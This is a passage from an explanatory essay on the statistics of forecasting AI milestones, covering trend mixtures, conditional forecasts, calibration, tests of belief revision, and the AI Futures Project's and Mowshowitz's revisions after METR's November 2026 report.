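*F* is not part of her model, so she should record it as an adjustment. She should also add *F* to the old forecast before comparing that forecast with the new one. The January 2025 forecast gave a 96.7% chance of arrival before 2040. A reader who saw that figure next to the new 93.4% would conclude that the slow start had made arrival by then less likely. With the same allowance for changes in the pace, the old figure would have been 92.4%.

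Whether the adjustment matters depends on the decision. Suppose a regulator could spend $1 million now to be ready for an arrival before January 2030, and being unprepared would cost $15 million. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of such an arrival is above 1/15, or 6.7%, so the regulator should spend the money at 11% but not at 3%. The adjustment also matters to a foundation that has promised to fund the research until the end of 2035, because the chance that its money runs out before the milestone nearly doubles, from 11% to 21%. A company that only cares whether the milestone is more likely than not before 2033 can ignore the adjustment.

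### Drift terms and mixtures of trends

A single factor makes the pace as uncertain next year as in ten years' time. A drift term is more realistic if changes build up gradually. The forecaster lets the pace change a little every year:

ln *V*ₜ₊₁ = ln *V*ₜ + μ + εₜ.

Here μ is the change she expects each year, and εₜ is a random change with a median of zero. If μ is zero and εₜ has a standard deviation of 0.29, the average pace over the next 5.8 years is about as uncertain as with the factor *F*. The log standard deviation of the average pace is lower over three years (0.29) and higher over 13 years (0.60). The probability of arrival is then about 8% instead of 11% before January 2030, and about 90% instead of 93% before January 2040.

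A drift term gives no reason for the changes. Forecasters who disagree about the reasons often find it more useful to name a few possible trends, make a forecast for each and combine them:

P(*T* ≤ *t*) = Σ *w*ₖ P(*T* ≤ *t* | trend *k*),

where *w*ₖ is the probability of trend *k*. If one unit of the invented forecaster's progress is a doubling of some measured quantity, a constant pace means exponential growth. A rising pace means growth faster than exponential, and a falling pace could result from slower growth in money, computing power or staff. The table uses these trends in place of *F*.

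| Trend from January 2027 | Weight | Median date | Before January 2030 | Before January 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace stays the same | 50% | October 2032 | 3% | 89% |
| Pace rises 10% a year | 25% | August 2031 | 7% | 99% |
| Pace falls 10% a year | 25% | January 2036 | 1% | 50% |
| All combined | | October 2032 | 4% | 82% |

The forecaster has to combine the probabilities from the three trends and then find the median. A weighted average of the three median dates would be about six months too late, because the falling trend has a very late median but only a quarter of the weight. That trend also includes about an 8% chance that progress stops before the milestone, so she would have to report some probability that it is never reached.

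The main weakness of a mixture, also visible in the table, is that it contains only the trends someone thought of. The mixture gives a 4% chance of arrival before 2030, against 11% with the factor *F*, because none of its three trends includes a sudden large speed-up.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have depended heavily on such weights. Its April 2025 model gave a 45% weight to time horizons growing faster than exponentially. titotal, a physicist who writes under that name, objected that many different curves fit the past data. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the group agreed but said it should have given faster growth even more than 45%. Its main argument was that steady exponential growth never reaches an infinite time horizon. METR measures tasks in human working time, so an AI system that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite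 horizon.

Another physicist took the opposite view in a comment to the AI Futures Project, arguing that no finite machine could have an infinite horizon and that an automated coder wouldn't need one. A software engineer does perhaps ten years of actual programming in a career, so a horizon of ten years would already be superhuman, and one month might be enough. Some of the disagreement is about definitions. If the time horizon measured a task's inherent difficulty, there would always be harder tasks, but if it is based on human working time, the scale ends where people can no longer compete.

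The group replied that it was reasonable to combine an exponential trend with a lower requirement for AC. Someone who expects slower growth and a lower requirement can arrive at the same date as someone who expects faster growth and a higher requirement. A forecaster who builds a mixture of trends should therefore choose a requirement for each one. If she combines one expert's exponential trend with another's ten-times-higher requirement, she may get a late date that neither expert believes.

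In August 2026, the group also used a mixture of three ways of dating AC, with each forecaster choosing the weights. The mixture protects the forecasters against a fault in one measure, but less so against a change that would affect all three, such as a shortage of computing power.

### Forecasts that assume a policy

Governments or companies could also decide to slow down. A forecaster can give each possible slowdown a probability and include them all in the mixture, or she can make her forecast conditional on no slowdown.

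Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project was unclear about whether its forecast dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns in AI development. Its supplementary documents implied that they did, but some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* stated that from then on the dates would assume AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". The group considered this more informative than guessing the likelihood of various slowdowns.

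A forecast that assumes no serious slowdown is useful because engineers may know a lot about technical obstacles and very little about politics, and readers who disagree with them about politics can still use their dates. But the median of such a forecast isn't the date by which the event has a 50% chance of actually happening. If there is any chance of a serious slowdown, the actual median is later, and readers can't work out how much later from the conditional forecast alone.

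Suppose the invented forecaster's dates assume that nobody restricts the research, and a reader thinks there is a 25% chance of a ban on all work from January 2027 to January 2030. With a ban, the remaining work would start three years late, so the chance of arrival before January 2033 would fall from 52% to 11%. The reader's overall chance of arrival before that date is 0.75 × 52% + 0.25 × 11%, or 42%, and their median is September 2033, ten months later than the published one. Anyone making plans that have to allow for restrictions needs to do a calculation like this, and two readers with the same technical forecast could reasonably reach quite different dates.

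A conditional forecast can also mislead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes how people ask what will probably happen if a policy is adopted when they want to know what the policy would cause. Governments may be most likely to restrict AI after a frightening advance, so AI may be closer to TED-AI than average in the futures where they do, even if the restrictions work. A forecaster who estimates a restriction's effect from those futures would underestimate the delay. It is better to change only the policy in the model. The AI Futures Project took a step towards this in August, when it began explicitly simulating the leading AI system's training, partly to estimate the effect of policies that reduce computing power.

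Conditional forecasts are also harder to check, because they can't be shown to be wrong if the condition fails. The exact wording of the condition therefore matters. In November, Lifland and colleagues assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which allows small delays that "as fast as is technically feasible" would exclude. If a company holds back a system for two months to test it, the stricter condition has failed, but the looser one arguably hasn't.

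### Why new data can widen a forecast

The AI Futures Project expects that another year of data will, on average, make its date for AC less uncertain, "or else we're messing something up", but evidence for a later date could make it more uncertain.

The average follows from a standard result, the law of total variance:

Var(*T*) = E[Var(*T* | *D*)] + Var(E[*T* | *D*]).

The left side is the variance of the arrival time before she sees the data. The first term on the right is the variance remaining afterwards, averaged over all the data she might see. Since the other term can't be negative, that average can't exceed the variance she started with. This limit applies only to the average, not to the variance after a particular set of data.

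In the invented example, the 90% interval in January 2025 was 11.0 years wide. The next table gives its width after different measurements in January 2027, without the factor *F*. The last column assumes that the pace falls by 5% a year from then on because money and staff grow more slowly.

| Measured pace, 2025–2026 | Width if the pace holds | Width if the pace falls 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 3.7 years | 4.5 years |
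| 0.65 | 7.2 years | 11.4 years |
| 0.28 | 12.6 years | 49 years |

In every row, she knows more about the long-run pace than she did in 2025. But the same percentage error in the pace shifts the milestone date by more years when the wait is long, so after a measurement of 0.28 her interval is wider than the original. The annual decline makes this much worse because it has longer to build up in slow runs. The slowest runs in the last row have almost stopped progressing when they reach the milestone, and at a slightly lower pace they would never have reached it.

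Evidence against an early AC could widen the AI Futures Project's forecast because it moves probability into years when computing power and staff grow more slowly. A forecaster can then truthfully say that she has learned a lot and is less certain of the date. She could avoid some confusion by also reporting how uncertain she is about the pace of progress, since that uncertainty has gone down.

### Adjusting for mistakes in the model

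All these methods assume that the model is otherwise correct. The AI Futures Project's April 2025 model gives some idea of how large the error can be when it is not. The group offered to pay people who found faults, and it paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. In the version that extended METR's time horizons, fixing the faults they found and a few smaller ones moved the median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The corrections alone nearly doubled the wait measured from April 2025, and a single bug accounted for nine months of the change.

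The 2025 model's median was December 2028, but Lifland gave 2030 as his own, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model that he couldn't specify. He later thought 2030 looked more accurate. He allowed less for unknown mistakes in the replacement model because the group had tested it more thoroughly.

In August 2026 Halstead adjusted his probabilities directly. His version of the model gave AC a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. To allow for automated hardware research, he also limited the simulated time between AC and TED-AI. Each run's limit was chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. A simulated wait of seven years therefore has a 50% chance of staying at seven years and otherwise falls to five or two. In a quarter of the runs he also set a minimum of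 six months, in case real research has bottlenecks that the model lacks. The group had recently found that its model omitted one such bottleneck, the time needed to retrain AI systems with newly discovered methods.

Adjustments like these can seem arbitrary, as when a forecaster picks 60% rather than 55%. When Lifland compared his forecast with Kokotajlo's on the AI Futures Project's blog, he guessed that the biggest difference in what they added to the model for AC was "a pure vibes-level difference": Kokotajlo thought progress in coding agents seemed to lead to AC in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland thought it seemed slower. titotal, a physicist, objected to the whole approach and argued that a model needs a strong theoretical basis or a good record before anyone bases decisions on it. titotal thought precise yearly forecasts of AI would only make people overconfident, and recommended plans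 that work under extreme uncertainty.

The group replied that nobody can avoid relying on some forecast. Lifland's example was a person deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. Someone who refuses to consider AGI because it is speculative acts as if it were far away, while someone who avoids all commitments like law school acts as if it might be near. Lifland thought a flawed model with an intuitive correction was better than intuition alone. He agreed that plans should be robust, but pointed out that "extreme uncertainty" can mean very different things, such as AGI being equally likely in each of the next thousand years or having a fair chance of arriving in the next three.

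This is a good argument for using a model and for not trusting it completely, but it doesn't justify any particular adjustment. The record doesn't yet either, because it contains only a few cases, and they may not all support adjusting in the same direction. If SAR arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues now forecast, a superhuman coder will presumably have arrived by then too, and the faulty model's forecast of December 2028 will have been closer than Lifland's forecast of 2030.

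A forecaster can at least make her adjustment easier to question by stating it as a chance that the model is badly wrong, together with what she expects in that case. If ε is that chance and *q* is the probability of arrival if the model is wrong, then

adjusted probability = (1 − ε) × model's probability + ε × *q*.

Suppose Halstead had given a one in eight chance to an unknown obstacle that would prevent AC before 2035. With *q* at zero, the model's 70% becomes 61% and its 90% becomes 79%, almost exactly his figures. He did not describe his reasoning this way, but a critic could dispute a one in eight chance more easily than a general feeling that 70% is too high.

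### Whether stated intervals are too narrow

If a forecaster's 80% intervals are the right width, about 80% of the results will fall inside them. People who forecast economic and financial figures have often done much worse. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey reported in 2013 that only 36% of stock market returns fell inside the 80% intervals that American finance chiefs had given for the following year. Michael Clements found in 2014 that professional forecasters of American growth and inflation were too confident when looking a year or more ahead, but not confident enough over shorter periods. One would expect this pattern from people who follow the current data closely and pay too little attention to how the trend might change.

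Statistical methods have also understated uncertainty. In the M4 forecasting competition of 2018, which used 100,000 time series, about 95% of the results fell inside the 95% intervals of the two most accurate methods. The organisers, led by Spyros Makridakis, said these were the first methods they knew of that did not considerably understate the uncertainty.

For AI, the best evidence is the survey of 421 forecasters about progress in 2025. They could add 80% intervals to their answers, and Epoch AI counted how many of those intervals contained the result.

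| Question | Number of intervals | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| Share of Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 111 | 73.0% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 111 | 57.7% |

The intervals contained the result 81% of the time across the five benchmarks, which is almost exactly right, and 65% of the time across the two questions about the wider world. There are 906 intervals but only seven results, so one unusual year for revenue could account for much of the difference. Fewer than half of the respondents gave intervals, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. Epoch AI also corrected the OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, and the share in the table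 may be based on the old score.

The error in the revenue forecast was mostly about the trend. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but correcting it would have removed only a small part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

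A forecaster whose past intervals were too narrow can estimate how much to widen the next ones. On a bell curve, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the middle, and a 65% interval extends only 0.94. If her 80% intervals have contained only 65% of the results, they therefore need to be about 36% wider. The invented forecaster's factor *F* has already made her interval 51% wider on the log scale, so she shouldn't also add the 36% unless the intervals that proved too narrow had included a similar allowance. However, the survey's respondents were looking only one year ahead, and her median date is almost six years away.

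## Judging whether revisions are the right size

In January 2027 the invented forecaster moved her median date later by 22 months. The milestone may be years away, and its date will be a single result that luck could explain. But once she has revised her forecast several times, readers can look for a pattern in the revisions. If they can predict the next one from what she already knows, she isn't using all her evidence.

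### Why past revisions should not predict the next one

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 36% chance of arriving before January 2030 and is waiting for a progress report. She thinks there is a 40% chance that the report will be good, in which case she would raise her probability to 60%. Otherwise she would lower it to 20%. Her expected probability after the report is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20%, or 36%, the same as today. If the calculation had given 30%, she would have had a reason to lower her forecast to 30% before the report came out.

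This follows from Bayes' rule. If *A* is the event and *D* stands for the possible data, then

Σ P(*D*) × P(*A* | *D*) = Σ P(*A* and *D*) = P(*A*),

where the sums run over everything she might observe. Her expected revision is therefore zero, whatever she knows at the time, including how she revised her forecast before. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Rises and falls need not be equally likely. In the example a fall is more likely, but a rise would be larger. If her revisions tend to continue in the same direction, she has been reacting too little to new evidence. If they tend to reverse, she has been reacting too much.

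A milestone forecast can fail this test even when the forecaster has made no mistake. Suppose she never measures progress and updates only because the milestone hasn't arrived. Her probability of arrival before January 2030 falls from 36% in January 2025 to 35% in 2027, 19% in 2029 and zero in 2030. Every revision is downward because her probability would rise only if the milestone arrived, when it would jump to 100%.

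The rule applies to probabilities and to the mean date, but not to the median date. Two years of data on the pace are as likely to move the invented forecaster's median earlier as later, but the later moves are bigger because her distribution has a long tail of late dates. If she treats the arrival time as 6 units divided by the long-run pace, she should expect the data to move her median about five months later on average.

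### The movement test

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) used the martingale property to build a test that doesn't require judging what the evidence meant. They measure the uncertainty in a probability *p* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in *p*. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Someone who keeps changing her mind without becoming more certain is probably overreacting, and someone who becomes very certain with hardly any movement is probably underreacting.

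The proof takes one line of algebra. If a probability goes from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (1 − 2*p*)(*q* − *p*).

The expected value of *q* is *p*, so the right side averages zero.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with a person who watches two coin tosses and starts with a 25% probability of two heads. Her uncertainty is 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, her probability drops to zero and the movement is 0.0625. If it is heads, her probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is also 0.1875.

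Now suppose a forecaster gives an event probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20%, 15% and 50% on five successive dates.

| Revision | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 30% | 0.0100 | 0.0300 | −0.0200 |
| 30% to 20% | 0.0100 | 0.0500 | −0.0400 |
| 20% to 15% | 0.0025 | 0.0325 | −0.0300 |
| 15% to 50% | 0.1225 | −0.1225 | +0.2450 |
| Total | 0.1450 | −0.0100 | +0.1550 |

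Movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal only on average, so we can't safely conclude from these few revisions that she was underreacting or overreacting. After three revisions, she had moved only a fifth as much as her gain in certainty would suggest, which looks like underreaction, but after the fourth she seemed to be overreacting. Even the jump from 15% to 50% isn't very surprising, because a good forecaster can have up to a 30% chance of making it at some point. The limit is 30% because half of the events that reach 50% should happen, so if more than 30% of her 15% forecasts later reached 50%, more than 15% of the events would happen.

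Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much movement would be suspicious in a single path. For someone who starts at 50%, total movement above 2.69 has less than a 5% chance, and they think the true limit is probably about 1.31. The invented path's total of 0.145 is far below both. They show that a single path can never prove underreaction, however little it moves. For averaging over many paths, they recommend a combined movement of at least 3, which would take about 21 paths like this one.

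The test also doesn't work on dates alone. A move from 2030 to 2035 is large for someone who was nearly sure the date would fall between 2028 and 2032, but small for someone whose range ran to 2100. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values could be common for a rational person with a wide enough range of possible outcomes. A forecaster who wants others to test her dates therefore has to publish her variance too. The expected squared movement in her mean date should equal the expected fall in that variance.

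### How real forecasters revise

Economists have mostly found that forecasters revise too little. In 1987 William Nordhaus studied successive forecasts of the same event, including forecasts of economic growth and energy use. Each revision tended to go in the same direction as the one before it. He concluded that forecasters were slow to incorporate news.

Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko used a related test in 2015. They took the average inflation forecast in a long-running survey of American professional forecasters and compared each revision with the error that remained. If the revisions had been the right size, they would have been unrelated to the errors. But when the average forecast rose by one percentage point, inflation later turned out about 1.2 points above the new forecast, so the average had moved only about 45% as far as it should have.

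An average can lag like this even if nobody in the survey makes a mistake. Suppose 100 people share the invented forecaster's original estimate of the pace, and each measures the pace separately, with independent errors as large as the uncertainty in that estimate. The true pace is 0.65 units a year. Each person correctly gives their own measurement half the weight, so the average forecast is about 0.81. After a second round of measurements, each person gives the data two thirds of the weight, and the average falls to 0.75. No single forecaster could have predicted that fall from their own measurement, but someone who saw all 100 first-round measurements could have, because the errors cancel and the average measurement is close to 0.65.

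Average forecasts also lag when some people don't update their old answers, which may have happened with many Metaculus users in 2025. So a slow average doesn't show that individuals react too slowly. Pedro Bordalo and colleagues reported in 2020 that individual professional forecasters overreacted to news more often than they underreacted, even for figures on which the average forecast underreacted.

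Augenblick and Rabin found the same thing outside economics when they applied the movement test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, these people's probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. Those who revised a lot on one question tended to do so on others, so the excess seems to be partly a personal habit. On the betting exchange Betfair, where prices combine many people's views of sporting events, movement and the fall in uncertainty were about equal.

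In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied which habits are associated with good forecasts. They used data from the Good Judgment Project, which won a four-year forecasting tournament run for American intelligence agencies. Volunteers made over 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions and could change their answers until a question closed. For each volunteer who worked alone and had updated on at least ten questions, the researchers measured how often the volunteer changed a forecast, how large the changes were, and how often the volunteer re-entered the same number.

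The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes. Weaker forecasters tended either to confirm their first answer or to make rare, large changes. Frequent updaters looked at more information and improved their forecasts while a question was open. People who updated in small steps made better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. A forecaster with a bad starting estimate therefore won't gain the same accuracy by moving away from it slowly.

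Some evidence suggests that people can be taught to make small, frequent updates. The researchers wrote in Scientific American that they gave an hour of training to about half the participants, chosen at random. The trained group then made smaller, more frequent updates and was more accurate. But most of the questions closed within a year, so participants got regular feedback. Someone forecasting AGI gets very little feedback and may face a single piece of news that justifies a large change.

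### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians since 2018

Few people have published as many dated AGI forecasts as Kokotajlo and Lifland. The AI Futures Project collected their medians up to January 2026. Both medians then moved a year and a half earlier, according to the group's April update, so the April figures in the table are the previous medians minus that amount.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
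|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | | 2035 |
| December 2024 or January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
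| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In August 2026 the group's dates moved slightly earlier. In November they moved much earlier, and the forecasters put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

Both men seem at first to have underreacted. Lifland moved his median earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2031, and six of his eight changes that followed another change went in the same direction as the one before. Kokotajlo made ten changes, leaving out the slight shift in August 2026, and seven of the nine that followed another change matched its direction. If each direction were a coin toss, the chance of at least six matches out of eight would be 14%, and the chance of at least seven out of nine would be 9%.

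That probability is not very low, and it depends on how one counts the changes. Kokotajlo's changes in August 2025, November 2025 and January 2026 could be one change of mind that he reported in three steps, with some rounding. Counting them as one leaves five matches out of seven, and the probability of getting at least five by chance is 23%.

The milestone also changed. Kokotajlo's November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", and his November 2023 figure was for AI that could automate 99% of remote jobs. In August 2026, the group added a condition of full technical speed, which can also make a date earlier without any news about AI.

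In 2018 Kokotajlo gave human-level AI a 30% chance by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave it 40%. The medians of 2070 and 2050 in these oldest entries are later guesses at what those probabilities implied, so a change of 10 percentage points became a change of 20 years. The movement test requires probabilities for the same event by the same date, and these are the only two entries in his history that give them. The movement was 0.01 while uncertainty rose by 0.03, but a single step like that can't show whether his revisions were the right size.

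The two histories are also not independent. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 mainly because of an argument that Lifland and a colleague had developed, though he suspected that events such as slower gains from larger training runs had already shaped his intuitions. He moved to the end of 2029 after talking to Greenblatt. Lifland moved to 2035 in mid-2024, partly, he said, because he had spent time around people who expected AGI sooner. Learning from well-informed people is reasonable, but if two forecasters move together after a conversation, their moves count as roughly one revision. Mother Jones describes the wider group of people who worry about AI takeover as "a small world", so a wave of revisions in that group is weaker evidence than the same number of independent revisions would be.

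The same caution applies to errors that all have the same sign. Todd found that nearly everyone, including himself, had expected too little progress over 18 months. In March 2025 he had extrapolated existing trends to the end of 2026, and those figures were too low. But the forecasts all covered the same 18 months, so one unexpected acceleration would have made them all too low.

The period since April 2025 looks more like overreaction, because both men moved their dates later and then earlier again. One judgement may explain part of the reversal. The AI Futures Project gave later dates in December 2025 partly because its new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Ten months later, METR found a larger speed-up than the group had expected. Moving the dates later was still reasonable if the evidence available in 2025 supported it, and a single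 reversal can't show that the forecasters usually overreact.

Measuring revisions in years can also mislead. Kokotajlo moved his median by 20 years during 2020, which cut the expected wait from about 30 years to about 10. In November 2026 Lifland moved his median for SAR from about 2030 to 2027. His revision was only three years, but it was proportionally larger because it cut the wait from about three and a half years to under eight months, if we use the middle of each year.

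Public forecasters may also have a reason to move slowly. Christiano (2018) argued that if people judge forecasters by comparing their old beliefs with their new ones, forecasters can protect their reputation by reporting a change gradually. One proposed remedy is to predict other people's changes of mind explicitly. Being able to reliably predict Lifland's next revision would be much better evidence of underreaction than the directions of nine past changes.

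### The dispute over November 2026

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic started an argument about whether people were revising their forecasts by the right amount. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thought many people were now "fixing their failure to update previously". He asked what they had expected a report from inside Anthropic to find. If they could have guessed its findings in September, they should have revised their forecasts then.

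METR's report changed Mowshowitz's forecast dates only a little because he had already moved them a long way. There had been earlier evidence that progress was accelerating. About six weeks before the report, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 or more. According to Mowshowitz, an earlier document for a Haiku model had implied that capabilities were growing about 1.7 times as fast as before, and METR's figure of 1.9 also covered newer internal systems. Todd had extended Anthropic's published data on automation and found that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027. Staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI had also been saying publicly that progress was accelerating.

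METR's report surprised Lifland and colleagues, whose model-based forecasts in August had put the chance of such a large speed-up below 4%. They said the report was the biggest reason for their revision, though not the only one. Davidson (2026) was also surprised, writing in *Updates from METR report* that AI was speeding up research much more than he had realised or expected, and that it was improving faster too. Mowshowitz noted that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

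The forecasters can also point out that the best evidence wasn't public. Mowshowitz accepted that someone who saw only the released systems could argue that Claude Mythos was a one-time jump, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. He had always doubted that explanation, and he thought the internal systems ruled it out. A company's statements about its own speed are also weaker evidence than an outside investigation, because fast progress helps it attract investors and staff.

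A rough calculation shows how both sides could be reasonable. Suppose two people start with a 4% probability that AI is dramatically speeding up research. The first thinks companies would often claim this even if it were false, so their statements only double the odds, and METR's report then multiplies the odds by 10. The second trusts the companies more, so their statements multiply the odds by 10. METR's report then mostly confirms what this person already believes, so it only doubles the odds.

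| | Start | After the companies' statements | After METR's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts METR more | 4% | 8% | 45% |
| Trusts the companies more | 4% | 29% | 45% |

Both forecasters reach the same final forecast, but in November the first revises by 37 points and the second by 16. The size of those revisions can't show who was right, because that depends on how credible the companies' statements were before anyone had checked them.

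Mowshowitz's criticism is strongest for the weeks between September and November. The group's August forecast could not have used the Opus 5.5 document, but a company estimate of at least 1.5 was a good reason to reconsider a probability below 4% without waiting for METR to report. The group revises about once a quarter, so its published forecast lagged behind the evidence even if its members' private views did not. The criticism is weaker for August but still has some basis. That month, Kokotajlo chose a slower growth rate for coding uplift than Anthropic's surveys implied, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, and Greenblatt's own forecast for 2026 turned out to be too low.

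The two sides also disagreed about whether SAR would arrive in 2027. Lifland and colleagues considered it likely, while Mowshowitz put it at somewhat under 50%. He said it would be surprising but not shocking if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. The gap between their 2027 estimates may be only 10 or 15 points, so the outcome will do little to show whose estimate was better. If one side had said 60% and the other 45%, the arrival of SAR in 2027 would favour the first by odds of only 4 to 3, and its absence would favour the second by 11 to 8.

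### Writing the revision down in advance

A forecaster can avoid much of this argument by stating beforehand how particular results would change her forecast. In January 2025, the invented forecaster could have worked out how different measurements in January 2027 would change her median date.

| Units covered by January 2027 | Median date she would adopt |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | October 2032 |
| 2 | January 2031 |
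| 3 | June 2029 |

When she measures 1.3 units, readers can compare her revision with the first row. If she revises to 2034 instead, she has to explain what else she learned or why she no longer trusts the original calculation. She can't quietly decide how much the data matter after seeing whether they support an earlier or later date. Kokotajlo did part of this in December 2025, when he listed revenue figures that would make his dates earlier or later, but he didn't say by how much.

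METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, published in August 2025, describes a pilot it ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight people experienced in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Participants gave one unconditional probability and others that assumed particular results from tests of AI systems.

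| Median probability of threefold acceleration | AI forecasting experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outperforms human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition removed most of the disagreement about acceleration. A very high score on RE-Bench, whose research tasks take about a day, would have changed little, because many participants already expected it by 2027. Someone who gave these answers and then made a large revision after a record RE-Bench score would have contradicted their own answers.

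A forecaster's conditional and unconditional probabilities also have to be consistent. The unconditional probability is the average of the probabilities with and without the result, weighted by how likely each outcome is. A superforecaster who says 8% overall and 18% given success on month-long projects can't give that success more than a 44% chance, because 0.44 × 18% is already about 8%. For an expert whose answers are 20% and 20.5%, success would be almost no evidence of acceleration unless the expert already thought it nearly certain. The table gives group medians, which need not be consistent, but researchers could check each person's survey answers.

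The experts and superforecasters remained far apart on what acceleration would do to society. They were asked about disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration. The written explanations suggest this was partly because experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were divided on that. Two people can give different conditional forecasts because they imagine different conditions, so the wording of the condition needs as much care as the numbers.

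METR considered the results only suggestive because there were just 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude. It is also too early to tell from the results whether anyone revised correctly after the November report. METR's estimate of about double the old pace was for one company and used a different measure, whereas the pilot's question required three times the old pace over two years. The last two-year period that could qualify runs from January 2027 to the end of 2028.

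The AI Futures Model can produce such conditional forecasts for any result it simulates. With the August parameters, filtering on METR's central estimate gives a median SAR date of February 2027, and Lifland and colleagues' own forecast of SAR sometime in 2027 was not a larger revision than that. Allowing for error in METR's estimate would make the model's date later, so Mowshowitz's lower probability could also be reasonable. METR had begun its work at Anthropic on 12 August, four days before the group published its August forecast. If that forecast had included a table of SAR dates for speed-ups of 1.2, 1.5 and 2, readers could have checked the November revision against dates published before the result was known.

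## When to rebuild the model instead of revising its output

Conditioning on new data selects from the futures a model already contains. If none of them resembles the real one, even careful filtering can give the wrong dates. Five signs suggest the model itself needs work, but each can have a more ordinary explanation, which the forecaster should check first.

| Sign | More ordinary explanation |
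|---|---|
| The model gave an observation a very low probability | The measurement is wrong, or she watched so many indicators that one was likely to surprise her |
| Her errors keep the same sign | One parameter is too high or too low, and conditioning will correct it |
| Two indicators need contradictory parameter values | One of them measures something else |
| Very few simulation runs survive a filter | She simulated too few runs or set too narrow a tolerance |
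| Someone finds a mistake | The mistake hardly affects the dates |

### How improbable the observation was

The basic test uses the P(D) of Bayes' rule, which statisticians call the prior predictive probability:

P(D) = ∫ P(D | θ) P(θ) dθ.

Any exact result is improbable, so forecasters usually calculate the chance of a result at least as extreme as the real one. In a simulation, that is the share of runs with a measurement at least as extreme. Under the hypothetical forecaster's model, a measured pace of 0.65 or less had a 27% chance, so she has no reason to doubt the model. A pace of 0.28 or less had a 3.6% chance, which is low enough to make her look for a fault in it.

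How much such a surprise means depends on how many indicators she was watching. If she follows *n* independent indicators, the chance that at least one gives a result with a probability of 4% or less is

1 − 0.96ⁿ.

With 15 indicators, the number in the February 2026 grading of *AI 2027*, this is 46%. (Indicators that move together give fewer separate chances of a surprise, so the real figure would be lower.)

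Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that her model is badly wrong, and that a wrong model would make the surprising result 40% likely. If she named the indicator beforehand, the surprise raises that chance to 53%. If she found it by searching through 15 independent indicators, the chance rises to at most 20%, because even with a sound model, at least one of the 15 would show such a surprise nearly half the time.

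In November 2026, the AI Futures Project was surprised by an AI-driven speed-up to which it had given a probability of under 4%. The speed-up is one of the main quantities in the group's model, not a minor indicator picked from a long list. Anthropic had also named a similar measure in advance. According to Cotra, the company's July 2026 safety policy set a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI was plausibly the cause.

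The measurement was surprising, but less so than the 4% suggests. The 4% is the chance that the true speed-up would be 1.7 or more, but the chance of measuring 1.7 or more is higher, because an error in METR's assessment could also produce that result. Under the rough prior used earlier for this speed-up, that chance is 10% after allowing for the statistical uncertainty in Anthropic's index, and 16% after allowing for METR's whole range.

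### Errors that keep the same sign

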